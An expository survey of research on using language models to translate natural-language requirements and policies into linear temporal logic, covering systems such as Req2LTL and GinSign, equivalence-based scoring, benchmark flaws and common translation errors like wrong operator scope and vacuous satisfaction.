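Robot commands are short, but requirements for real machinery often have several clauses and nested conditions. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 such requirements from two spacecraft systems and asked GPT-4o to translate them directly. It identified 98.5% of the propositions but often combined them incorrectly, so only 49 of its formulas were correct.

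The Req2LTL system therefore uses the language model only to break the requirement into a tree, which an ordinary program then converts into the formula. A shortened version of one of the paper's examples is "At all times, if both navigation modules are in use, the angle is the average of their readings, unless the system switches to one module or GPS returns."

1. The model removes the outermost layer. "At all times" becomes G, at the root of the tree. If a requirement has no such phrase, the model assumes G.
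2. It looks for a word such as "eventually" or "next" that governs everything left. There is none here.
3. It looks for a connective that splits the rest in two. "If" gives an implication, with "both modules are in use" (*d*) on the left and everything else on the right.
4. It does the same to each part. "Unless" splits the right-hand side into "the angle is the average" (*w*) and "the system switches to one module or GPS returns", and "or" splits that into *s* and *g*.
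5. When a part can't be split any further, the model rewrites it in a standard form, such as a variable, a comparison sign and a value.

The program checks that every operator has the right number of branches, then converts the tree into G(d → (w U (s ∨ g))). GPT-4o had written G((d ∧ ¬s ∧ ¬g) → w), which turns the "unless" clause into an extra condition on when the rule applies. Once both modules are in use, the tree's formula requires the average until *s* or *g* occurs, even if *d* becomes false in between, whereas GPT-4o's formula stops requiring it as soon as *d* is false.

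The tree's formula agrees with the reference answer that Ma and colleagues used for scoring, but that reference is questionable. Because it uses U, it requires the system to eventually switch to one module or regain GPS. A spacecraft that correctly averaged both readings for its whole mission would violate the formula. W would fit "unless" better. An accuracy figure measures agreement with formulas that experts wrote, and experts can misuse the same operators that models do.

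By that measure, Req2LTL got 88.4% of the requirements right with GPT-4o as its language model. Accuracy fell to 65.2% when the model wrote formulas without the tree, and to 58.9% when it produced the whole tree at once, so working in stages mattered at least as much as the tree. On short academic sentences, Req2LTL did no better than NL2TL. This makes sense because fewer than a tenth of those sentences have conditions nested two deep, compared with 63% of the spacecraft requirements. Ma and colleagues left out requirements with exact deadlines, such as "within 5 seconds", because plain LTL has no operator for them.

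### Answering questions instead of writing

In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues at ETH Zürich (2026) asked whether a translator needs to generate text. They use a classifier that takes a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and gives each answer a probability. Their classifier, Laya, has 421 million parameters and fits on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card.

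Their simpler translator has a fixed catalogue of questions. For the command "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", four of them matter:

| Question | Possible answers | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Must the robot visit a place? | yes, no | yes |
| Which place? | street_5, parking_lot_2 | street_5 |
| Must the robot avoid a place? | yes, no | yes |
| Which place? | street_5, parking_lot_2 | parking_lot_2 |

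Each pattern in the catalogue has a ready-made formula. "Visit" gives F *street_5* and "avoid" gives G ¬*parking_lot_2*, and a short program joins them with ∧. Schön and colleagues give each question its own learned output, while all the outputs share one reading of the sentence. One run of the model therefore answers all the questions, instead of a separate run for each.

This translator can't produce a formula that its catalogue doesn't cover. If the catalogue can express a fraction *c* of the formulas people want, and the model gets a fraction *a* of those right, overall accuracy is *c* × *a*, and training can't raise it above *c*. On one test, the catalogue covered 674 of 678 formulas (99.4%), but accuracy was 80.0%, and nearly all the errors were wrong answers to the questions.

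For nested rules a catalogue would need a separate pattern for every combination, so the group built a second translator that works down from the top of the formula. At each open position it asks which symbol belongs there. The options are the operators and the propositions named in the sentence. Suppose that whenever the robot is at street 5, it must keep out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. With # marking an open position, the translator proceeds as follows:

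| Run | Formula so far | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | G |
| 2 | G # | → |
| 3 | G(# → #) | street_5 and U |
| 4 | G(street_5 → (# U #)) | ¬ and house_4 |
| 5 | G(street_5 → (¬# U house_4)) | parking_lot_2 |

The translator builds the formula as a tree, from the top down. A proposition ends its branch, "not" or "always" adds one position below it, and "until" or "implies" adds two. One run of the model fills all the positions on a level. At level 16 the translator allows only propositions, so the formula has to end there. The translator never revises earlier choices, so a wrong choice near the top spoils everything below it.

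Schön and colleagues compared their translators with small language models that they fine-tuned on the same data. Qwen2.5-1.5B was the most accurate of these language models. Times and energy are per sentence.

| Test | Translator | Accuracy | Time on a laptop | Energy on a laptop | Time on a Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot commands with new place names | One-run catalogue | 80.0% | 0.055 s | 0.84 J | 0.87 s |
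| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.1% | 0.26 s | 5.56 J | 2.24 s |
| Formula shapes absent from training | Level by level | 66.3% | 0.27 s | 4.84 J | 7.47 s |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.2% | 0.20 s | 4.15 J | 1.90 s |
| Commands for a mine rover | One-run catalogue | 95.4% | 0.062 s | 0.92 J | 1.31 s |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.6% | 0.59 s | 12.77 J | 6.37 s |

Translation takes much less compute with the catalogue. The level-by-level translator improves accuracy on unfamiliar formulas but takes about four times as long as Qwen on the Raspberry Pi. Claude Opus 5.5, running in a data centre, scored 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2% on the three tests.

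Every command in the mine rover test came from the catalogue's own eleven families of patterns, so the result measures only how well the method works when designers decide beforehand which kinds of rule a person may state. This restriction may suit a company whose rules mostly have the form "no X before Y", but the method would still translate a rule of an unforeseen kind into one of the listed patterns.

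### Why a valid formula can still be wrong

GraFT, Req2LTL and the ETH translators are all designed to produce output that obeys the grammar of temporal logic, but grammatical output can still fail to match the sentence. In GraFT, the list of legal tokens depends only on what the model has already written, not on the English sentence. If the model swaps A and B in the Main Street command, it writes F B ∧ (¬B U A). Every token is legal, but the robot now has to visit the store before the bank.

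On the spacecraft requirements, 89.3% of the formulas GPT-4o wrote without any help were valid, but only 43.8% were correct. In Lang2LTL's translation step, the fine-tuned models' most common error was producing a valid formula that matched none of the known types.

The ETH level-by-level translator is an extreme case. If it finds no known proposition in a sentence, it returns ⊤, the formula that is always true. Schön and colleagues chose this fallback so that the output would always be valid, and none of their tests needed it. But every trace satisfies ⊤. If a company used such a translator for its refund policy and the translator failed to recognise "refund", the company would get a valid formula that allowed everything.

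Guaranteeing valid syntax can even hide a problem. When a parser rejects a malformed formula, somebody has to look at the sentence again. But a model forced to produce valid syntax may turn the same sentence into a wrong formula that passes every automatic check. This is a reason to keep the classifier's probabilities and send doubtful sentences to a person, rather than to give up the grammar.

Sometimes the wording alone doesn't determine the meaning. Under one spacecraft requirement, the control system had to start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL translated the phrase as F, which allows any delay, but the engineers meant X, which means the next step. Nothing in the wording indicates X, so a translator would need to know how the engineers use the phrase.

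### Why grounding is a separate problem

Temporal operators such as "until" mean the same thing whether the sentence is about a warehouse, a spacecraft or a refund policy, so a model can learn them from one field and use them in another. But what counts as "shipping" or "approval" depends on the particular system, so a model can't learn it by practising with operators.

Each part can therefore fail while the other succeeds. If Lang2LTL had matched "the bank" to the wrong bank, its formula would have had the right structure but sent the robot to the wrong place. A test that compares lifted formulas would count this as a success. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* that such tests had made translators look better than they were. They built a benchmark that scores lifting, translation and grounding separately, and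 found that existing systems did the first two reliably but struggled with grounding. In one benchmark sentence, a robot has to drop off "the long chair", and the system must match this phrase to the object named *bench* in its software.

This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, whose model found nearly all the propositions but failed on the structure. The results probably differ because the sentences do. The benchmark's sentences come from 43 templates with fairly simple logic and deliberately varied names. Spacecraft engineers use fixed names for their components but write more complicated clauses. A company's policy could easily have both varied names and complicated clauses.

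The wording of a sentence doesn't always determine which parts become operators and which become propositions, because the right formula also depends on what the robot can do. "Stay away from the gas leak" could be translated as G ¬*at_leak*, but one robot in the benchmark has an action called *avoid*, so for that robot the whole phrase is a single proposition, *avoid(active_gas_leak)*.

In *GinSign*, the same group (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the translator a *signature*, which lists the system's actions, the known objects and places, and the types of thing each action takes. For "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping", lifting and translation give F(A ∧ F B). A small classifier then grounds B, "deliver it to shipping", in two stages. It first chooses an action from the signature, here *deliver*. Since *deliver* takes an item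 and a location, the classifier then chooses one of each, here *backpack* and *loading_dock*.

Choosing in stages keeps the lists short. If a robot had 5 actions that each took one of 80 items and one of 10 locations, there would be 4,000 propositions to choose from. In stages, the classifier considers 5 actions, then 80 items, then 10 locations, or 95 options altogether. It also can't choose a location where an item is required, or an item where a location is required. Because the lists are part of the input, the same classifier can work with a new machine. English and colleagues report that 95.5% of GinSign's complete formulas were logically equivalent to the correct ones, 1.4 times the rate of the best earlier system.

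As with grammar, though, the classifier always assigns each placeholder a proposition from the signature, even if none is suitable. Suppose a refund agent's software has a tool for *requesting* approval but records no event when a supervisor grants it. The classifier would then probably map "a supervisor's approval" to the request, and the agent could satisfy the formula without waiting for an answer.

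The refund rule can also lose "for that charge" during lifting. The sentence becomes "A requires B", and the words that link its two halves are hidden inside a placeholder, where the translator can't use them. GinSign can't restore the link because it fills in fixed names such as *loading_dock*, and the first-order version of the rule needs a variable for the charge.

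## How often is the translation correct?

Published accuracy figures for translating English into temporal logic run from below 10% to 100%. Much of the spread comes from differences between the tests. In some, the model gets a short sentence with the propositions already marked, while in others it has to work out everything from a long description. Researchers also differ on when to count a formula as correct.

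### Scoring a formula

Most tests compare the model's formula with a reference formula that the researchers treat as the right answer. The simplest measure, exact match, requires the two to be identical character for character, so it rejects many good answers. If the reference is (¬r) W a and the model writes G(r → O a), the model scores zero, although the same traces satisfy both. In *VERIFY*, Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026) tested several small models on a new dataset. The best one wrote an equivalent formula for 31.5% of the sentences but an identical one for only 5.4%.

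Recent studies therefore mostly test logical equivalence. One formula *entails* another if every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, and two formulas are equivalent if each entails the other. To check whether φ entails ψ, a program searches for a counterexample, which is a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ. It then swaps the formulas and searches again. If neither search finds a counterexample, the formulas are equivalent. There are infinitely many traces, but a program can convert any LTL formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads a trace step by step, and search the states instead. Tools such as Spot and NuSMV do this.

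Suppose the reference is (¬r) W a, no large refund before an approval. Five possible translations would score as follows:

| Model's formula | Entails the reference? | Does the reference entail it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(r → O a) | yes | yes | equivalent |
| (¬r) U a | yes | no | too strict: an approval must eventually come |
| G ¬r | yes | no | too strict: no large refunds at all |
| r → O a | no | yes | too weak: covers only the first step |
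| (¬a) W r | no | no | different rule: no approval before a refund |

The last four formulas all score zero on equivalence, but they would cause different problems. With G ¬r, the company's agent could never issue a large refund, and somebody would soon complain. With r → O a, the agent could issue unapproved refunds from the second step onwards, and the monitor would report nothing. Checking for one-way entailment distinguishes these two errors.

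The verdict can also depend on whether traces are finite. G F m and F G m are equivalent over finite traces, where both require *m* at the last step, but not over infinite ones. Several of the benchmarks below assume infinite traces, so their verdicts may not always hold for an agent's finite session.

Running both formulas on sample traces and comparing the results takes less computation than checking equivalence, but it can miss serious errors. For example, G ¬r and the reference both accept a session without refunds and reject one with an unapproved refund. They differ only on traces with an approved refund. In *Are Large Language Models Fluent in Declarative Process Mining?*, Fionda, Ielo and Ricca used both kinds of test. They had models turn sets of 5 to 20 business rules into English and back into formal rules. Most models scored well on the share of traces, up to ten steps long, on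 which the original and new rules agreed. Many of the same models did poorly on equivalence. The trace scores were probably high because most traces break a large set of rules under either version.

### When the propositions don't match

Checking two formulas for equivalence makes sense only if they use the same propositions. If the reference is G(r → O a) and the model writes G(refund → O approval), the checker treats *r*, *a*, *refund* and *approval* as four unrelated propositions. It will find a trace where *r* is true and *refund* is false, and report that the formulas differ.

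Renaming solves this only when the propositions correspond one to one. The model could write G ¬u, where *u* stands for "a large refund without approval", and no renaming would turn that into the reference. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* that models often fail to split sentences into small enough propositions. "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" should become ¬p ∧ ¬q, but several models treated the whole sentence as a single proposition.

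Researchers usually avoid the problem by giving the model a list of propositions along with the sentence. This makes scoring possible, but it spares the model from picking out the right phrases itself. Danso and colleagues tested that step separately. Models scored between 25% and 79% with a brief prompt, and all scored above 77% with detailed instructions. The score combines the share of the right phrases that a model found with the share of its phrases that were right.

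The effect of leaving out the list varies. On security rules, such as those for logins and sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote equivalent formulas 38% to 59% of the time with the list and 40% to 47% without it, after people had matched up the propositions by hand. Danso and colleagues drew 56 rules, but the percentages imply that they could score only about 35 formulas in each condition, so the difference may be noise. Quansah and colleagues found a much larger effect with a small Llama 3 model. It got 28.2% of the formulas right when they fine-tuned it with definitions of the propositions and 7.7% when they fine-tuned it without them.

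### Why one study found only 24%

For their main experiment, Danso and colleagues collected 447 sentences with reference formulas, 306 from a benchmark built around mistakes people commonly make with LTL and 141 from textbooks and similar sources. They gave the sentences to seven general-purpose models, six of which were released before 2025, and used NuSMV to compare the models' formulas with the references.

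The study compared three prompt formats. The minimal one listed the operators, and the detailed one added a grammar and a definition of each operator. In the third, the model completed a Python program by building the formula from ready-made parts, roughly like `Always(Implies(r, Once(a)))`, and another program converted the result into LTL. On average, 24.4% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, though the best models exceeded 61% with the Python format. About half of all outputs were malformed.

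The 24.4% average is hard to reconcile with the detailed results in the same paper, which give average equivalence as 46.2% for the Python format, 32.1% for the detailed prompt and 31.9% for the minimal one. Any average of those three numbers would be at least 31.9%.

The malformed outputs are also concentrated in two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each of the other five, at least 85% of formulas were valid, and for GPT-4o at least 95% were. Each test had 447 sentences, but the two outliers have between 762 and 875 recorded outputs per test, nearly twice as many as they should, so the invalid half may come from a fault in processing the results. Among the formulas that NuSMV could compare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 235 of 417 right (56%) with the detailed prompt and a few examples, and GPT-4o got 53% right under the same conditions.

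The benefit of Python, where the model builds the formula in code, is less clear than it looks, because the two models that exceeded 61%, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran only in that format. Two models ran in all three formats. With examples in the prompt, and again counting only comparable formulas, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 43% with the minimal prompt to 56% with the detailed one and 65% with Python. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 51% with the minimal prompt to 47% with the detailed one and stayed at 47% with Python.

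By Danso and colleagues' own definitions, slightly more formulas were too weak than too strict, although they conclude that the errors suggest "a tendency toward over-specification", meaning formulas that forbid too much. They call a formula *sound* if the reference entails it and *complete* if it entails the reference. A formula that is sound but not complete is too weak, because it accepts every trace that the reference accepts and some others. In their results, 34.5% of formulas were sound, 31.5% were complete and 24.4% were both, so about 10% were too weak and 7% were too strict. The difference is small, but its direction matters because a formula that is too weak lets violations through.

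The confusion may come from the terms. Fionda and colleagues define soundness and completeness the opposite way, so when they found more sound translations than complete ones, they could correctly conclude that the models' rules were often too strict. The two studies therefore disagree about which error is more common, although they use the same wording.

Models translated rules about the past, such as G(r → O a), more accurately than the average suggests. In Danso and colleagues' detailed results, every model scored higher on these rules than on rules about the future, although the paper describes them as slightly harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got 70% to 73% of them right, compared with 61% to 64% for rules about the future. When the task was in Python, the same model could also tell whether a trace satisfied a formula at least 98% of the time. It could evidently interpret the operators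 but had difficulty translating English into formulas.

Judging by these results, good models from 2024 translated about half of a deliberately difficult set of sentences correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025, did not clearly improve on this, scoring between 46% and 54% on a sample of 56 sentences from that set. The sentences were chosen because people misread them, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements about what the English means.

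In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about translation into first-order logic. They argue that flaws in existing datasets and scoring methods can misrepresent models' abilities. They designed a test to separate understanding from memorised patterns, and found that current chat models translated well.

### Why some scores are near 100%

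At the other extreme, English and colleagues found that a fine-tuned T5 model correctly translated 94.9% to 99.9% of the sentences in four older datasets and every sentence in the three parts of their own benchmark. In these tests the sentences already had placeholders, so the model only had to choose and arrange operators. The benchmark also has just 43 templates, so a model that has seen them in training has little left to work out.

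General-purpose models do worse on the same templates. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on the benchmark's 42 distinct formulas. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 76%, which is lower than T5's score even though Claude is a far more capable model.

Unstated conventions may explain part of this gap. One of the benchmark's sentences requires that if A is true now and B is true at the next step, C must be true at the step after that. Its reference formula begins with G, which applies the rule throughout the trace, although the sentence doesn't include "always" or any similar word. A model trained on the templates can learn to add the G. But Bayat and colleagues' prompt includes an example that translates a conditional sentence without a G in front, and a model that follows this example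 will get the benchmark's sentence wrong. With the G, the formula for the refund rule covers the whole session; without it, the formula covers only the first step.

Scores also fall when the model has to ground the propositions. English and colleagues gave three GPT models the correct lifted sentences and asked them to match each placeholder to an action and its objects. The best results were:

| Scenario | Single propositions grounded correctly | All propositions in a sentence grounded correctly |
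|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 82.3% | 68.6% |
| Traffic lights | 69.5% | 51.4% |
| Warehouse | 34.4% | 13.0% |

The warehouse has 80 kinds of object to choose from. These models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, so current models would probably do better.

English and colleagues report that the best system scored 54.4%, 60.1% and 46.2% in the three scenarios on complete translation, from sentence to grounded formula. The warehouse figure seems too high, given that the best method grounded only 13% of warehouse sentences completely. The three scores almost exactly match those from another test in the same paper, in which a formula only had to accept one sample trace and reject another. If the complete-translation scores come from that test, they overstate how many formulas were equivalent to the reference.

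### How accuracy falls with complexity

Bayat and colleagues wanted to know whether scores would stay high on more complicated formulas. They used Spot to generate random formulas and kept 897 that were distinct, possible to satisfy and not trivially true. They added 578 rewritten versions with the same meanings. A program turned each formula into stilted but accurate English, and three language models paraphrased the result. This gave 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. The largest formula, drawn as a tree, had 80 nodes, compared with 33 for the largest in the benchmark by English and colleagues.

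With only instructions in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7% of the sentences correctly, GPT-5.5 62.8%, GPT-5.4 59.0%, Mistral Medium 51.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 44.5%. Adding a few examples raised these scores by 0.4 to 4 percentage points.

Bayat and colleagues fitted a logistic regression for each model to see what made sentences difficult to translate. The regression estimates how the odds of a correct translation (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) change with each feature while the others stay fixed. In the table, increasing a feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e^b, where *b* is the combined coefficient. The last column applies this to a sentence that a model would otherwise have a 68% chance of translating correctly.

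| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 68% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the automaton | −0.815 | 0.44 | 48% |
| Size of the smallest equivalent formula | −0.438 | 0.65 | 58% |
| Depth of nested temporal operators | −0.257 | 0.77 | 62% |
| Length of the English sentence | −0.090 | 0.91 | 66% |

Automaton size had the largest estimated effect, while sentence length hardly mattered. Automaton size reflects how much a program must keep track of while it reads a trace, so a long sentence that lists ten forbidden tools may be easier to translate than a short one with an exception inside an "until" clause.

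Some of the errors came from the benchmark. Bayat and colleagues inspected every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly and rewrote it if it was unfaithful to the formula. They changed 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. The correction could only raise scores, because nobody checked the paraphrases for which at least one model's translation had been marked correct. Still, any benchmark that uses sentences written by a language model without a similar check may be counting good translations as errors.

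Random formulas are also a harsh test, since few people would want to write most of them. The refund rule G(r → O a) is at the easy end of the scale, with only five nodes and two nested temporal operators. But simple logic doesn't guarantee a correct translation. When Bayat and colleagues turned suitable formulas into instructions for a vehicle moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 had to interpret phrases about driving as well as the logic, and it got only 48.4% right.

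Most of the failures in this pipeline came from translation. The software found a controller for the vehicle for 97.3% of the correctly translated instructions it supported, and every controller it produced satisfied its formula.

The VERIFY dataset contains more than 200,000 examples that combine complicated logic with realistic wording. Quansah and colleagues generated formulas with a program, checked them with Spot and converted each one into a structured form of English. A language model then invented a setting in one of 13 fields, such as finance or home automation, and wrote a natural description. People reviewed 10,000 of the examples and found errors in fewer than 1%.

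The five models that Quansah and colleagues fine-tuned wrote equivalent formulas for 22% to 32% of the sentences. Between a quarter and a third of their outputs were not valid formulas. Forcing the models to follow the grammar would have prevented this error. These were small models from 2024 or earlier, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current systems could translate the same sentences.

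### Results for models of 2026

Better models translate more accurately on the same test. GPT-3.5-Turbo translated 15% to 32% of Danso and colleagues' sentences correctly, depending on the prompt, and GPT-4o translated 49% to 55%.

Schön and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5, a model from late 2026, once on each of three tests. Its accuracy ranged from 74.0% on unfamiliar formula shapes to 97.2% on mine rover commands. They counted a formula as correct only if it was equivalent to the reference, and counted invalid output as wrong. The results suggest that a leading model now gets nearly all simple, well-defined commands right but still makes frequent mistakes on less regular ones. All three tests involve robots, so they do not show how well it would translate a company's refund policy.

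Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested text closer to ordinary business documents. They took 15 requirements from seven real software specifications and asked six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to translate each one five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and report perfect or nearly perfect scores on most of the requirements.

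This method is more lenient than a comparison with a single reference, because it accepts any reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous sentence. That is arguably fairer to the model, but a company needs the interpretation it had in mind. The test also used only fifteen requirements, which Newcomb and Ochoa chose partly because they suited LTL. A rule that needs more than LTL, such as one requiring approval "for that charge", would be a poor fit for this kind of test.

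One of their measures, pass@k, needs care. It is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model made *n* attempts at a requirement and *c* were correct, then

**pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)**

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. If three of five attempts are correct, pass@1 is 60%. But pass@3 is 100%, because any three attempts must include a correct one. The higher figure is useful only if somebody can recognise the correct formula among the three.

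Newcomb and Ochoa also measured a model's consistency as the share of pairs of attempts that gave the same answer. If four of five attempts agree, 6 of the 10 pairs match and the score is 0.6. Disagreement is a useful sign that a sentence may be ambiguous or difficult, but agreement is weaker evidence that the translation is correct, because a model that misreads a sentence the same way five times gets a perfect score.

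### From one rule to twenty

Accuracy per sentence can give a misleading impression of how well a whole policy will come out. If a policy has 20 rules and a model translates each one correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are correct is

**0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36**

So nearly two times out of three, at least one formula is wrong. The same calculation with other accuracies gives:

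| Accuracy per rule | Probability that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|
| 74.0% | 0.2% |
| 91.0% | 15% |
| 95.0% | 36% |
| 97.2% | 57% |
| 99.7% | 94% |

The first, second and fourth rows use Claude Opus 5.5's scores on Schön and colleagues' tests, purely as an illustration.

Translation errors, like violations over a long task, probably cluster. For instance, a model might confuse U with W in several rules. Clustering would make a fully correct policy more likely than the figure in the table. At 95% per rule, the probability that all 20 are correct could be as high as 95%, if the errors always occurred together, or as low as zero, if every policy contained exactly one error. The average number of wrong formulas is 20 × 0.05 = 1 in every case.

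A mistranslated formula will be wrong in every session, whereas an agent that works directly from the written rule may break it in some sessions and follow it in others. But the company can look for the error in the formula before the agent starts work, and has to correct it only once.

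## In what ways does a translation go wrong?

A wrong formula is too weak if it accepts every trace the rule allows and also some that the rule forbids. It is too strong if it rejects every trace the rule forbids and also some that the rule allows. Many wrong formulas do a bit of both, letting some violations through while blocking some legitimate work. The refund rule has plausible mistranslations of all these kinds:

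| Wrong formula | Trace | Under the rule | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(r → O a), without "for that charge" | approval for charge 17, refund on 17, refund on 23 | violation | accepted |
| (¬r) U a | an order lookup and nothing else | allowed | violation |
| G(r → F a) | refund, then approval | violation | accepted |
| G(r → F a) | approval, then refund | allowed | violation |

The correct formula for the first row is ∀c G(r(c) → O a(c)). The other rows involve only one charge, so G(r → O a) is enough.

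If the formula omits "for that charge", it is too weak, because one approval early in a session satisfies the requirement for every later refund. Nobody has a reason to complain, since the customers get their money and the monitor reports no violations.

(¬r) U a is too strong because it requires an approval in every session. A monitor would flag most sessions on the first day, so somebody would soon check the formula. The error would be harder to spot if a program used the formula to plan the agent's actions. The agent could satisfy it by asking for an approval in every session, and supervisors would then approve refunds that no customer had requested.

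G(r → F a) requires approval after the refund instead of before it. This mistake is easy to make because the order is only implicit in "requires approval". It also turns a safety property into a liveness property, so a monitor can't treat an unapproved refund as a violation and stop it. Properly approved refunds are reported as violations when the session closes. Staff might discover that a second approval after the refund stops the alerts, since the trace {a}, {r}, {a} satisfies the formula, but unapproved refunds would still get through.

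Errors that block legitimate work can go unnoticed for a while. If a formula wrongly forbids refunds during a product recall, nobody will find out until there is a recall.

Results from Danso and colleagues give some idea of how common each effect is. Their percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tricky sentences, with no examples in the prompt, work out to 25 correct formulas out of 54, with 14 too weak, 4 too strong and 11 that were neither. With examples in the prompt, 9 were too weak, 7 too strong and 8 neither. This is a small sample of hard sentences, but it gives no reason to expect most errors to be noticeable.

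### Operators in the wrong place

The scope of an operator is the part of the formula it applies to. In G(r → O a), the brackets put the whole implication within the scope of G. Without them, under the usual conventions, the formula becomes (G r) → O a, which means "if the agent issues a large refund at every step, there is an approval at the first step". Any session with at least one step that isn't a large refund satisfies this, so the agent could look up an order and then issue a large refund without approval, and the trace would still satisfy the formula.

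Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, found that scope was the most common problem in their system's output. They examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed automatic checks for contradictions and for formulas that are always true:

| Error | Share of the sample |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope | 41% |
| Confusion between "until", "weak until" and "release" | 28% |
| Wrong, missing or invented proposition | 17% |
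| Proposition misunderstood in its context | 9% |
| Other | 5% |

In one case, the system wrote (p U q) → r instead of the intended p U (q → r). The two formulas differ on the trace {p}, {q}. The system's formula is false because p U q holds but r is false at the first step. The intended formula is true because q is false at the first step, so q → r already holds.

The system is built on a fairly small model, and its test formulas are more deeply nested than most company rules. But scope also caused the most errors when Danso and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, both on the tricky sentences and on security rules. Ma and colleagues found much the same when they prompted a model directly with spacecraft requirements. Misread timing and flattened nesting each accounted for nearly half of the errors.

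"Release" is a less familiar operator related to "until". The formula p R q requires *q* to stay true up to and including the step where *p* becomes true, or to the end if *p* never does. If a translator writes R instead of U in the refund rule and changes nothing else, the result is (¬r) R a. Every session that doesn't open with an approval violates this formula, so the company would notice the error at once.

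Confusing "always" with "eventually" can be much harder to notice. F(r → O a) is satisfied if the implication is true at just one step, and it is true at any step without a large refund. An agent that greets the customer and then issues ten unapproved refunds satisfies the formula.

Leaving out "eventually" can make a formula too strict. One of Ma and colleagues' spacecraft requirements states that in a certain navigation mode, the output "will be set" to one of four computations. The engineers meant that the output would eventually be set, but GPT-4o wrote a formula that requires it to be set as soon as the mode is valid. A system that takes one step to choose a computation violates GPT-4o's formula but not the engineers'.

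### Rules that never apply

A session without large refunds correctly satisfies G(r → O a) because *r* is never true in it. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*, and it becomes a problem when *r* cannot be true in any session.

Suppose the company replaces its refund tool with a new one called "issue credit", and nobody updates the test for *r*. From then on, *r* is false at every step. Whatever refunds the agent issues, the compliance report shows no violations, because every trace this system can produce satisfies the formula. The formula isn't a tautology, which is a formula that every possible trace satisfies. It is still correct, so nobody could find the fault by studying the formula alone. Actual tautologies are easier to detect, and they made up 7.4% of all the errors Quansah and Bonnah counted.

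A formula can also be vacuous in exactly the cases that matter. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a requirement that allows operators to override a system manually except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. If *e* and *h* stand for these conditions and *p* for "override is permitted", GPT-5 mini's formula was essentially

**G((¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)**

This covers the ordinary case, in which neither condition applies and an override is permitted. But when EMCON is active, the left-hand side is false, so the formula is satisfied whether or not the system permits an override. The formula therefore doesn't enforce the exception, which was the point of the requirement. Reversing the implication gives G(X p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)), which permits an override *only if* neither condition applies. Only 5 of the 30 formulas the models wrote for this requirement were acceptable.

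A translation can reverse an implication by confusing "if" with "only if", as people have long done. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists reversed implications among translation errors and traces the category to a 2008 analysis of about 604,000 wrong answers by logic students. Reversing the implication in the refund rule gives G(O a → r), which requires a large refund at every step once an approval has arrived, but allows any number of refunds if no approval ever comes.

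### Propositions that track the wrong thing

The operators can be right while a proposition is true at the wrong steps. The effect then depends on which side of the arrow the proposition is on:

| Proposition | True too often | True too rarely |
|---|---|---|
| *r*, a large refund | It counts exchanges as refunds. **Blocks legitimate work** | It misses refunds made with a second tool. **Lets violations through** |
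| *a*, an approval | It counts requests for approval. **Lets violations through** | It misses approvals given by phone. **Blocks legitimate work** |

Whether anyone notices a fault can therefore depend on which proposition it affects. Quansah and Bonnah found that general-purpose models often used proposition names that were not on the list they were given. If a monitor treats an unknown name as false, an invented name for *a* blocks every large refund, and the company finds out the same day. An invented name for *r* can go unnoticed, because the rule no longer blocks any refunds.

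Models also pack too much into one proposition. Newcomb and Ochoa saw this often when models chose their own propositions, and recommend explicitly telling models to limit each proposition to a single event or state. Models also put logic inside propositions, as in "the system state changes to…", which could describe an event or the state that follows it. Suppose a model turns "a large refund with a supervisor's approval" into a single proposition *b* and writes G b. This formula requires an approved refund at every step, so a step where the agent only greets the customer violates it. With separate propositions for the refund and the approval, the translator could have connected them with an implication.

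Some models created a second proposition instead of negating the first, such as "connection unsuccessful" alongside "connection successful". A program that reads the formula treats the two as unrelated, so it will allow traces where both are true, or neither is, unless somebody adds a formula that rules them out.

In their error analysis, Newcomb and Ochoa recorded missing content most often (32 times), followed by badly formed propositions (29 times). Under one requirement, only the user who started a call could talk, and the others could only listen. Many formulas covered the caller or the listeners but not both. Dropping "for that charge" from the refund rule is a similar error.

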